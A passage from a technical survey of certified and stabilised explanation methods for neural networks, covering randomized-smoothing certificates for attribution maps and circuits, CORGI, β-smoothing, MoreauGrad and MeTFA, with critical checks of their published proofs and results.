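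Sparsifying spreads the scores out, because a pixel that always makes the top fraction scores 1 and one that never does scores 0, however similar their gradients are in size. It also fixes the total of the scores, since every black-and-white map contains the same number of ones. If each map marks K/2 pixels, the final scores add up to K/2, so fewer than K pixels can score more than 0.5. A pixel marked in at least half the copies scores at least 0.5 and is therefore in the top K. It stays there under attack if ρ is tiny compared with σ and the sample is very large. With 2ρ/σ = 0.2 and 8,192 copies, a score of 0.5 is only guaranteed to stay at or above 0.36, and the guarantee weakens to staying in the top 1.4K. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps the sparsifying step but certifies pixels individually.

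Another gap in the certificate is that it compares the sampled map of one image with the exact map of the other, which nobody can compute. In practice, the second map also has to be estimated from a finite sample, and the certified overlap does not include the sampling error this adds.

### How small the certified change is

Levine and colleagues computed their ImageNet bounds on 64 images with a ResNet-50. The bounds use ρ = 0.03, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Here ρ is the Euclidean length of the whole change, over all 150,528 values, rather than a limit of 3% on each pixel. Changing every value by one grey level, or 1/255, gives a length of about 1.5, which is 50 times the certified size. An attacker who changes only 59 values by one grey level is outside the certificate. Rounding a photograph to whole grey levels, as normally happens when an image file is saved, is typically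 a change of length 0.44 or so.

The floor depends on the ratio of ρ to σ, so more noise would certify larger changes. But covering a change of 1.5 at 2ρ/σ = 0.2 would take noise with a standard deviation of 15, which would obliterate the photograph, since the whole range from black to white is 1. The alternative is to keep the noise moderate and accept lower floors, but with 8,192 copies, even a perfect score has a floor of zero once ρ reaches about 1.87σ. For σ = 0.3, that is 0.56, still well short of a change of one grey level everywhere.

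### Attacks on the sparsified maps

Since the certificate covers such small changes, Levine and colleagues also attacked the maps directly, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. The attack used gradients to find the most damaging direction. Sparsified SmoothGrad has no usable gradient because its scores jump between 0 and 1, so they tested a relaxed version that sets the top 1% of scores to 1, sets everything below the top 10% to 0, and keeps graded scores in between. This version was significantly more robust than SmoothGrad and about as robust as Quadratic SmoothGrad, measured by the overlap of the top quarter of the scores.

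Quadratic SmoothGrad's result shows that an explainer may resist attacks well even if its certificate is practically zero. The relaxed version's certificate also appeared to be far below the overlap that survived the larger attacks, though those attacks were not the strongest possible. The attacker worked on a separately trained network with smooth activations in place of ReLUs, and averaged over only 512 copies, while the map under attack used 8,192. An attacker with full access to the real network could probably do more damage.

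A second experiment, on MNIST, tested whether adversarial training for classification also protects explanations. This defence for predictions retrains a network on images altered to make it choose the wrong label. Under an attack on the gradient map, the retrained network kept 58.5% of the top quarter of pixels, and an ordinary network kept 57.3%. Two unrelated maps would share 25% on average. The lack of improvement makes sense because the training is meant to keep the label correct, and the attack doesn't change the label.

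Levine and colleagues then trained a network to keep its gradient map steady by penalising the difference between the maps of an image and its altered copy. The overlap exceeded 80% under the same attack, with only a slight loss of accuracy. The measured gain is much larger, but the method has no certificate and requires control of the model.

### A tighter bound from differential privacy

Setting scores to 1 or 0 discards a lot of information, since a pixel just below the cut-off gets the same score as the least important pixel in the image. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead scores each pixel in a noisy copy only by its rank, with scores decreasing smoothly from the top rank to the bottom. The final map is again the average over copies.

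The proof uses ideas from differential privacy, which was developed for releasing statistics about a database without exposing anyone's record. Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of a randomised procedure's outputs can shift when its input changes slightly. Rényi differential privacy measures this shift with the Rényi divergence.

If the scores add up to 1, each pixel's score is its chance of winning a lottery. The lottery adds noise to the image, draws a rank at random with higher ranks more likely, and picks the pixel that holds that rank. Moving the image by a Euclidean distance L shifts the distribution of noisy images by a divergence of αL²/(2σ²), where α can be any value above 1. Ranking the pixels and drawing one cannot increase this divergence, so an attacker can change each pixel's chance of winning only by a limited amount.

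Liu and colleagues then calculate the smallest divergence that would push a given number of pixels out of the top K, which comes from making the pixels just inside and just outside it equally likely to win. If this is more than the attacker's change can produce, the overlap is certified. For example, suppose K = 1, the top two pixels have chances of 0.30 and 0.20, and the others share the remaining 0.50. Equalising the top two requires a divergence of about 0.010 when α is close to 1, so the top pixel is safe against any change up to about 0.14σ. Levine and colleagues calculate their floors as if the attacker could do the worst possible damage to every pair of pixels at once, whereas Liu and colleagues apply a single limit on divergence to all the pixels together.

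The published comparison of the two bounds uses a different measure of size, L∞, the largest change to any single input value. For noise of 0.1 and a change of up to eight grey levels per value, Liu and colleagues report a certified overlap of 48%. They explain that the earlier certificate does much worse because converting it from Euclidean distance to L∞ weakens it by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input values.

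This L∞ result is very likely wrong, because that loss is unavoidable. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a classifier's certificate relies on independent noise, the L∞ change it can cover shrinks with the square root of the number of input values. The proof includes the generalised Gaussian noise that Liu and colleagues use. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any noise distribution, showing that as images get larger, the necessary noise eventually obscures the picture.

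Both results concern classifiers, but a certificate for every possible explainer would also certify the predicted class, because one possible explainer gives its top score to a different pixel for each class. For an image of ImageNet size, noise of 0.1, and a class that wins 99% of the noisy votes with the runner-up taking the other 1%, Kumar and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about half a grey level. The error seems to come from a step in Liu and colleagues' proof that calculates the divergence for one input value but does not sum it over the image. The certificate for Euclidean distance does not use this step, so it still holds.

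Their measurements don't depend on the proof. They used a VGG-16 network and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection in which people have marked the position of each object. They designed the attack against the plain gradient map and then applied the altered images to both smoothed explainers. With 50 noisy copies, their method kept about 10% more of the top pixels than Sparsified SmoothGrad, a figure that the journal version gives as about 12%. The difference was larger with fewer copies:

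| Noisy copies | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, Liu and colleagues | 51% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| Overlap, Sparsified SmoothGrad | 22% | 42% | 54% | 57% |

Ties probably explain much of the difference when there are few copies. With five copies, a sparsified score can take only six values, so thousands of pixels have the same score and their order is arbitrary. The sliding scale produces few ties, so an auditor who can run only a handful of gradient computations per image has good reason to prefer it, although neither explainer has a useful certificate with so few copies. The sliding scale also placed more of its top pixels inside the marked objects. This shows agreement with the people who marked them, but the network may have relied on something else.

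Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, extended the top-K guarantee to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model and pass the cleaned image to the transformer. This changes the input to the prediction as well as to the explanation, so it is not purely an explainer-side defence. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the work but could not verify either of the two theorems they examined in its stated form. They found a counterexample to one and re-proved the top-K part of the other using Liu and colleagues' argument. They had more success reproducing the experiments. For one explainer, the share of pixels its map correctly assigned to object or background under attack rose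 from 73% to 77%, but running times increased more than tenfold in some cases.

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) provides a guarantee for a different kind of model, which combines predictions made from random subsets of the features. The method reuses those predictions to compute the explanation, so it adds little computation.

### A certificate without noise

All the certificates for images so far require an explainer that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) certifies an existing explainer, class activation mapping (CAM), without changing it. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, weights the feature maps by the network's final-layer weights for the predicted class instead of by gradients. It works only on networks that average each feature map to a single number before the final layer.

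The CORGI algorithm takes an L∞ limit on the change to the image and works through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest values each neuron could take. This gives a range for every cell of the class activation map. If the lowest possible value of every top-K cell is at least as high as the highest possible value of every other cell, the set of top-K cells cannot change. CORGI repeats the calculation with different limits to find the largest one that passes. Unlike the sampled certificates, CORGI's result has no probability of error, but the calculation requires the network's weights.

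Gu and colleagues tested CORGI on 48-by-48-pixel images of traffic signs, using a network with four convolutional layers. For one no-entry sign and the top 15 cells, the certified radius was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a quarter of a grey level, so any change to an image stored in whole grey levels would exceed it. Across 200 signs of two types, the smallest successful attack they found was typically about five times the certified radius. A certified radius can't exceed the size of a successful attack, so even a perfect certificate could be at most about five times larger for a typical sign.

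Both the certificate and the attack size grew with the gap between the K-th and (K+1)-th scores. This suggests a simple precaution for anyone who reports the top features of a map: choose K where the scores drop sharply. CORGI is still limited to small networks, and even on these it takes about a minute per image.

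## Guarantees for single pixels and for circuits

The top-K certificate guarantees how many of an image's highest-scoring pixels will stay in the top K, but not which ones. That is little help to a radiologist who wants to know whether to trust one bright spot on a heat map. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* gives each pixel its own guarantee by taking a vote among noisy copies of the image, and it works with any explainer. In 2026 the same researchers used a similar vote to certify circuits, the internal parts of a network that researchers credit with a particular behaviour.

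### A vote on every pixel

The method works like Sparsified SmoothGrad but can use any explainer. In the map for each noisy copy, it sets the top K% of the scores to 1 and the rest to 0. It then labels a pixel "important" if the pixel's share of 1s across the copies is above a threshold τ, and "unimportant" if its share of 0s is above τ. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose K = 25% and τ = 0.75. The method labels a pixel important if it ranks in the top quarter in 98 of 100 copies, and unimportant if it ranks there in only 2. If it ranks there in 60 copies, the method abstains.

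The option to abstain comes from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which certified segmentation models. These models assign every pixel of a picture to a class such as road or pedestrian. A certificate for the whole labelled picture would fail if one pixel were unstable, so the method abstains on unstable pixels and keeps the guarantee for the rest.

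The certified radius, measured by Euclidean distance, is

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The main experiments use σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or 0.10.

The formula follows from the lemma behind the top-K certificate, which states that Φ⁻¹ of a pixel's vote share changes by at most ρ/σ when the image moves by a distance ρ. Φ⁻¹ is above 0.674 for a share of more than 75% and 0 for a share of one half, so the image has to move by at least 0.674σ before the pixel can lose its majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

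This argument shows that a pixel keeps its majority, which is slightly weaker than the published theorem's guarantee. According to the theorem, a pixel labelled important keeps that label everywhere within the radius. But if a pixel has 76% of the votes, a change of length 0.10 could reduce its share to about 51%, which is still a majority but is below τ, so the method would abstain. An attacker within the radius can therefore remove labels from parts of a certified map. Switching a label from important to unimportant would take a change of more than 0.20, because the share would have to fall from above 75% to below 25%.

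### How many votes a label takes

As with Sparsified SmoothGrad, a finite number of copies can only estimate a pixel's true share of the votes. The risk of any wrong label grows with the number of pixels. An ImageNet photograph needs 50,176 decisions, so even a 0.1% risk of error on each could produce about 50 wrong labels. Fischer and colleagues correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence for each pixel, which keeps the risk of any wrong label in the image at 0.1%.

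With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, the correction means a pixel needs about 96 votes to get a label. The method abstains on a pixel with 90 votes, even though its true share is probably well above 75%.

It also explains why, in the appendix of *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, raising τ to 0.95 reduced the share of certified pixels to zero for every explainer. A pixel whose true share was exactly 95% would win all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote is not strong enough evidence. Certifying any pixel at that threshold would take at least 346 copies, and with 346 only pixels with a unanimous vote would be certified.

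### Twelve explainers on five networks

The experiments compare 12 explainers on 100 ImageNet photographs, with 100 noisy copies of each. Five of the explainers pass a signal backwards through the network: the gradient map, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, LRP, and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. RISE and Occlusion hide parts of the image, and Occlusion does this by sliding a blank square across it. The other five are CAM, Grad-CAM and three variants of them. The networks are four convolutional ones (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152 and VGG-11) and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified all the photographs with high confidence, so the results may not hold for images classified with less confidence.

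Each explainer ran at the input layer, where it scored individual pixels, and at the final layer, where it scored the cells of the network's last feature maps (a 7 by 7 grid in ResNet-18). The final-layer scores were then scaled up to the size of the image.

There are three measures:

- **Share certified:** the percentage of pixels that get either label.
- **Localization:** four photographs of different classes form a 2-by-2 grid, and the score is the share of certified important pixels that fall in the photograph of the class being explained. Chance is 25%.
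- **Deletion:** the test blanks out the certified important pixels, starting with the most important, and records how far the network's confidence in the class falls.

The table gives the broad pattern for ResNet-18.

| Explainer | Input layer: share certified | Input layer: localization | Final layer: share certified | Final layer: localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Highest | Near perfect at K = 10% | High | Good |
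| LRP | Second highest | Near perfect at K = 10% | Below the CAM family at larger radii | Good |
| Gradient map | Almost none | Highest at K = 50%, from very few pixels | Among the highest | Chance |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost none | Lowest of the backward-pass explainers | Among the highest | Chance |
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | Almost none | High at K = 50%, from very few pixels | Below the CAM family at larger radii | Good |
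| Occlusion | Low | Near perfect at K = 10% | High | Good |
| CAM family | Low | Below chance | High | Good, best for CAM and Grad-CAM |

Strict voting rules alone do not explain the near-total abstention for gradient maps. Fischer and colleagues used the same threshold and number of copies, with more noise (σ = 0.25), on street scenes, and their segmentation models abstained from only 6% to 11% of pixels. Training on noisy images gave those models an advantage, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the ranking of pixels in a gradient map changes a great deal from one noisy copy to the next.

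The paper attributes the poor results of the backward-pass explainers other than LRP to their reliance on the size of the input values. That may be true of Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, which multiply by the input, but the plain gradient map did just as badly without doing so. A more general explanation is that the gradient jumps at the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions.

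RISE's lead may be partly due to its coarse masks. It builds them on a grid of 6 by 6 cells, each about 37 pixels wide and high, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores. The paper attributes the lead to random masking instead, because Occlusion, which hides squares in a fixed pattern, did much worse at the input layer. But Occlusion's square is only 16 pixels wide, so the two methods differ in the size of the hidden area as well as in randomness.

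### When a high score is worth little

At the final layer, the gradient map and Guided Backpropagation got some of the highest certification rates, even though they didn't locate anything in the image. Their maps formed a nearly constant grid pattern whatever the image contained. The paper attributes this to max-pooling, but ResNet-18 has only one max-pooling layer, close to the input. Average pooling at the end of the network is a likelier cause, because it gives every position in the last feature maps equal weight, which makes the gradient the same at every position. The maps are stable because they barely depend on the image, much like those of an explainer that gives every pixel a score of 1.

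An explainer that ranks pixels at random can also get a high share of pixels certified. At K = 10%, it would leave each pixel out of the top group in 90% of the copies. This exceeds the 75% threshold, so with enough copies the method would certify every pixel as unimportant and the explainer would score 100%. With only 100 copies, the 96-vote requirement happens to limit this to about 2% of pixels. At K = 50%, a random ranking splits the votes evenly and earns no labels, so this is the safest setting for comparing explainers.

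Localization has the opposite weakness, because the score ignores pixels on which the method abstained. An explainer can score well by certifying only a handful of pixels in the correct photograph. The gradient map's high score at the input layer comes from the few pixels that passed the vote.

In the deletion test at the input layer, confidence fell most steeply for LRP and RISE and least for Grad-CAM. This is some evidence that the pixels marked by LRP and RISE affect the network's output. But the test deletes more of the image for explainers with more pixels certified as important. At the final layer, the first deletion changed the prediction for most explainers, including the gradient map and Guided Backpropagation. The paper suggests that deleting a grid pattern damages the image enough to change the prediction, wherever the important features are.

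Based on all three measures, the paper recommends LRP and RISE. The evidence for RISE is broader because it also performed well on the vision transformer, on which LRP and CAM were not tested. An outside auditor could also use RISE with this certificate without access to the network's internals.

### What the pixel certificate leaves open

The radius of 0.10 is about three times the size of the change in Levine and colleagues' ImageNet tests, but only a fifteenth of the size of a one-grey-level change in every value. The largest radius in the experiments is 0.22, for noise of 0.33, and most explainers had fewer certified pixels as the noise increased.

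More copies would help only a little. With σ = 0.15 and 100 copies, even a unanimous vote can't support a radius above about 0.15. With 10,000 copies, the limit would be about 0.44. Each copy needs its own explanation, and RISE uses 6,000 masks per explanation, so certifying one photograph with 100 copies takes at least 600,000 runs of the network.

The guarantee also applies only to the voted map. A hospital that displays an ordinary Grad-CAM map cannot rely on it, because a tiny change to the image could still alter that map completely. The hospital would have to display the voted map, including the areas where the method abstained.

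### From pixels to circuits

A circuit shows which parts of the network, rather than of the input, produce a behaviour. These parts might be neurons, image channels, or connections between the layers of a language model. To find a circuit, researchers usually collect examples of the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, score every part of the network on them, and keep the parts with the highest scores. A different set of photographs may produce a different circuit, so the circuit may reflect the choice of photographs.

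Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply the vote to this problem in *Certified Circuits*. They delete examples from the dataset at random, each with probability p_del, instead of adding noise to an image. They run the circuit-finding algorithm on 1,000 of these reduced datasets and count how often each part of the network appears in the circuit. Using a threshold τ, they then certify each part as in or out, or leave it undecided. The certified circuit contains only the parts certified as in.

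The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed the formula in *RS-Del* for malware detectors, which an attacker can try to fool by inserting, deleting or overwriting bytes in a program.

Random deletion protects against all three kinds of edit because it often removes the edited examples. Suppose someone replaces one photograph, and p_del = 0.6. Random deletion removes the photograph at that position from 60% of the reduced datasets, so the replacement can change the votes of only the other 40%. A channel with more than 95% of the votes will therefore keep more than 55%, which is still a majority. After two replacements, random deletion removes both from only 36% of the reduced datasets, and the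 majority is no longer guaranteed. The formula also gives a limit of one replacement, since log(0.55)/log(0.6) is 1.17, which rounds down to 1.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged by up to r edits, but they again prove only that the majority vote stays the same. A channel whose share of the votes falls from 96% to 56% keeps its majority but drops out of the certified circuit. With up to r edits, a part certified as in the circuit can become undecided, but it cannot become certified as out.

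### How the certified circuits performed

For the main image tests, Anani and colleagues searched a ResNet-101 for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 photographs per class and choosing from 3,840 channels. They used p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph in 50. To test a circuit, they set every channel outside it to zero and measured how often the remaining network gave the right class. They did this on ImageNet and on four collections of more unusual images: ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers), OOD-CV (objects in unfamiliar settings), ImageNet-C (here, blurred photographs) and ImageNet-O (objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes).

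The next table gives the highest accuracy of each kind of circuit and the share of channels needed to reach it. The ordinary circuits come from a single run of the same algorithm on the full set of photographs.

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels, ordinary | Channels, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
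| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate on all five collections. But the accuracy measure is lenient, because it tests the crocodile circuit only on images from the crocodile class. A network that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Removing channels that serve other classes may make that answer more likely, which would explain how a circuit can reach 94% on photographs where the whole network scores 7%. The ImageNet-O result also supports this explanation, because none of the objects in that collection belong to an ImageNet class, so a score of 98% cannot mean that the circuits recognised them correctly.

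An explanation of a network should also account for its mistakes. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call these cues spurious and count their removal as an improvement. Removing them may make the circuit a better watch detector than the original network. But if the network does use wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit omits something an auditor would want to know, and may be a worse description of the network as a result.

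The large gains also depend on how the algorithm scores channels. The table uses relevance scores. When Anani and colleagues used average activation instead, accuracy rose only from 80% to 82% on ImageNet and from 20% to 36% on ImageNet-A. With rank-based scores, the gains were 1 to 4 percentage points. On the vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 points.

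The evidence for stability itself is stronger. Across 40 repeated runs with different random deletions, two certified circuits for the same class shared an average of 97% of the channels that appeared in either. When Anani and colleagues searched for the circuits again using the more unusual images, the certified circuits generally changed less than the ordinary ones, except on ImageNet-O.

Certification also takes little compute here. Deleting one photograph does not change the scores of the others, so the algorithm can score each photograph once and reuse the results. Finding a certified circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary one. The pixel certificate cannot reuse results this way, because every noisy copy is a new image.

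### Large radii on small datasets

Anani and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on three simple tasks. One requires the model to identify who received an object in a sentence about two people. Circuits were selected from 32,491 candidate connections, using 100 example prompts per task. On new prompts of the same kind, ordinary and certified circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuits used 38% to 75% fewer connections. The certified radii were 9, 42 and 50 edits, and the radius was 59 in one test with altered prompts.

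The larger radii need a second look because they use p_del = 0.99. At that rate, a reduced dataset contains on average one prompt out of 100, and about 37% contain none. No connection can win 85% of the votes, the lowest threshold in these tests, unless the empty datasets also vote for it or the program skips them. If they vote, much of the agreement comes from runs with no information about the task. If the program skips them, the deletions lose the independence that the theorem requires, and by the same reasoning as before, the radius of 42 would fall to about 24.

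The radius of 9 does not have this problem because it uses p_del = 0.95, which leaves about five prompts on average and almost never removes them all. Large radii also make sense for large datasets. With 1,000 photographs per class and p_del = 0.99, each reduced dataset still has about ten photographs. At a radius of 59, which covers changes to about 6% of the photographs, the certified circuits beat the ordinary ones on all five image collections.

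### Edited datasets and manipulated inputs

The circuit and pixel certificates protect against different kinds of interference. The circuit certificate depends on how many examples change, not on how much each one changes. With a radius of 1, someone could replace one crocodile photograph with a picture of a teapot without overturning any certified majority. But an invisible change to all 50 photographs counts as 50 edits, which is far outside the guarantee. The pixel certificate covers only tiny changes, but they can affect every pixel.

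A circuit also describes a behaviour across many examples, so the certificate does not help determine whether one applicant or patient has manipulated the explanation of a single decision. The certificate is more relevant when several people contribute examples and one of them may be careless or dishonest, but it offers no protection if a dishonest supplier chooses the whole dataset.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) deal directly with changes to the input in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They prove that a fixed circuit's output stays within a distance δ of the whole network's output for every input in a region, such as all images within a given distance of a photograph. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. They also give a separate guarantee in which the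 parts outside the circuit can take any values they could have for inputs in the region, instead of only being set to zero.

This guarantees agreement with the model, which the circuit certificate does not. Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input could break the agreement between the network and circuits identified by testing on samples. But Anani and colleagues note that the verification works only for small networks and simple image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

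Hadad and colleagues also give a toy example in which several different circuits are correct. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. It combines the parts' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and the result always equals x₂. One part computes x₂ by itself, so it is a complete circuit. Two other parts compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, which combine to give x₂, so they form a second complete circuit that shares no parts with the first. An algorithm that returned different circuits on different runs would be unstable even if each circuit was correct.

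## Other explainers built for stability

Certificates for attribution maps take a lot of computation and cover only tiny changes. Other designs also leave the model's predictions unchanged, but aim for explanations that are more stable or take less computation in practice.

### Explaining a rounded copy of the network

β-smoothing, the cheaper alternative to SmoothGrad in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, computes the explanation from a copy of the network that has the same weights but replaces every ReLU with

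softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. The slope of softplus, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), climbs gradually from 0 to 1. With β = 100, moving z from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the slope from almost 0 to almost 1, much as in a ReLU. With β = 1, the same change in z raises it only from 0.475 to 0.525.

Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a limit for the whole network. If two images p and p₀ get the same score for the predicted class, their gradient maps, scaled to length 1, differ by at most

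βC × d(p, p₀)

Here d is the distance between the images along the surface of images with that score, and C involves products of weight sizes across the layers. A smaller β gives a tighter limit. But those products are likely to make C very large for a deep network, and d can be much longer than the straight-line distance if the surface is strongly curved. The theorem gives good reason to expect rounding to help, but it doesn't provide a usable number.

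For a network with a single ReLU unit, β-smoothing is exactly SmoothGrad averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. The noise distribution is close to normal, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β if the unit's weight vector has length 1. The two methods are not equal for deeper networks, and the only evidence that they are similar there is that their maps look alike. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

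Both methods resisted manipulation better than the plain gradient in Dombrowski and colleagues' test, in which the attacker knew about the smoothing and tried to make a VGG-16 network's map match a chosen target. Over 100 attacks, the two methods did about equally well, for both gradient and LRP maps. But for most of the six explainers tested, the attack on the β-smoothed map ran for at most 500 steps, compared with 1,500 for most attacks on plain maps, and used a lower learning rate. The altered images were about as far from the originals in both cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but a longer attack on the smoothed maps might have narrowed the gap.

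Tang and colleagues object that softplus had already failed. The network in Ghorbani and Abid's earlier attacks used softplus in place of ReLU, and its explanations were still easy to manipulate. The objection is inconclusive because the effect of softplus depends heavily on β. Attackers use softplus because a ReLU network has no useful second derivatives to follow, so they work on a softplus copy and then try the result on the original. They want a large β, which keeps the copy close to the original, and Dombrowski and colleagues' attacks raise it from 10 to 100. A defender, however, wants β near 1. If the earlier attacks used a large β, their success is unsurprising.

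In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) raise a more serious objection. They argue that using one network to decide and another to explain defeats the purpose of the explanation. SmoothGrad also explains a different model, but that model's output is an average of the original's outputs on nearby inputs, which isn't true of a deep softplus copy. At z = 0, a ReLU outputs 0 and softplus with β = 1 outputs 0.69, and errors of this kind feed into every later layer. The method doesn't guarantee that the copy predicts the same class as the original, so anyone who uses it should check the copy's prediction for the image.

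### MoreauGrad: the gradient at a nearby point

In 2023, Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, proposed to smooth by searching instead of averaging. Their explainer uses the Moreau envelope of the class score g:

g^ρ(x) = min over x̃ of [ g(x̃) + ‖x̃ − x‖² / (2ρ) ]

The method searches near the image x for an image x̃ with a low class score, subject to a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between them. A larger ρ weakens the penalty, so the search goes further. If x* is the best point, the MoreauGrad map is the gradient of the envelope, (x − x*)/ρ. A pixel scores highly if changing it is part of the most efficient way to lower the class score.

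The map also equals the original network's gradient at x*, wherever that gradient exists. MoreauGrad therefore avoids Rieger and Hansen's objection to softplus, because it explains the original network, although at a point near the image rather than at the image itself.

The function g(x) = |x| shows why the map is steadier than the plain gradient, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. With ρ = 1, the search from any x between −1 and 1 ends at 0, so the map equals x in that range. Moving from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the map by 0.2 but the plain gradient by 2.

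Zhang and Farnia's guarantee requires a limit λ on how sharply the score curves downwards. If ρ is less than 1/λ, a change of length ε in the image moves the map by at most

ε / min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ)

The best choice is ρ = 1/(2λ), which gives a limit of 2λε. But a ReLU network can also have downward kinks, like the ridge of a roof, and no λ is large enough for those. Zhang and Farnia therefore average the score over Gaussian noise first. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, this gives λ = L/σ and a limit of 2Lε/σ at best. However, the averaging alone, which is SmoothGrad, already limits the map's movement to Lε/σ, so the extra search makes the worst-case guarantee twice as loose.

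It may still do better in practice. In the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200x₂), λ is 400, so the guarantee holds only for ρ below 0.0025. Zhang and Farnia set ρ to 1 for normalised images, which is too large for the guarantee to apply here. Even so, the map at (0, 0) changes from (1, 2) to about (1, 0.008), because the search moves x₂ only to the nearest trough of the sine term. The first feature now correctly ranks first.

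They compared the explainers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes, using Levine and colleagues' attack. They measured top-K overlap, SSIM and the distance between normalised maps, and report that MoreauGrad did better than SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad and the unsmoothed explainers. The results are charts without printed values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. MoreauGrad's maps were about as far from the plain gradient as SmoothGrad's, so its advantage did not come simply from more smoothing.

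There are two reasons for caution. Zhang and Farnia trained the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks with softplus, which may make explanations more stable by itself. Attacking MoreauGrad also requires working out how the end point of a search depends on the image, which is harder than doing the same for SmoothGrad's average. Some of MoreauGrad's advantage may therefore come from a less effective attack.

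A sparse version adds a penalty on the total absolute change to the pixels. The search then leaves most pixels unchanged, so they score zero and the map is cleaner.

### MeTFA: the median instead of the mean

A few extreme scores can shift an average a lot, especially when there are few noisy copies of the input. Gan, Ji and colleagues therefore estimate the median of each pixel's scores in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022). Their method, Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA), works with any explainer.

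One method explains N noisy copies of the image and sorts the N scores for each pixel. Whatever the distribution of the scores, each is as likely to fall above the true median as below it, so the number above it behaves like the number of heads in N fair coin tosses. This gives a confidence interval for the median, even when N is small. The smoothed map averages only the scores inside the interval.

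With ten copies and 95% confidence, the published rule keeps the second-lowest to the eighth-lowest score. Suppose a pixel's scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.33, but MeTFA gives 0.19, because it drops the two outliers. (It drops only one score at the bottom, so it leans slightly towards low values.)

MeTFA can also label pixels, calling a pixel important if its median score is significantly above a threshold. With ten copies, this means that at least nine scores exceed the threshold. Gan and colleagues do not correct for the number of pixels, because that would take many more copies. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, chance could produce as many as 540 wrong labels. The pixel certificate does correct for the number of pixels, which is one reason it abstains so often.

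The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from using a small sample of noisy copies. It puts no limit on how far the median can move when somebody alters the image, so MeTFA has no certificate.

When Gan and colleagues added noise to the input on DenseNet-169, MeTFA reduced the spread of RISE's scores from 0.120 to 0.059. For gradient maps, most of the benefit comes from using many copies and little from the median. With 50 copies on ResNet-50, MeTFA cut the spread to about 26% of the plain gradient's. This was 9% lower than SmoothGrad's spread in the same setting, which implies that SmoothGrad alone cut it to about 28%.

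Gan and colleagues measured accuracy by restoring each map's top pixels to a blank image, removing them from the full image, and comparing the model's confidence in the two cases. MeTFA lowered RISE's score slightly, from 0.40 to 0.37, but raised it from 0.38 to 0.85 on noisy versions of the images.

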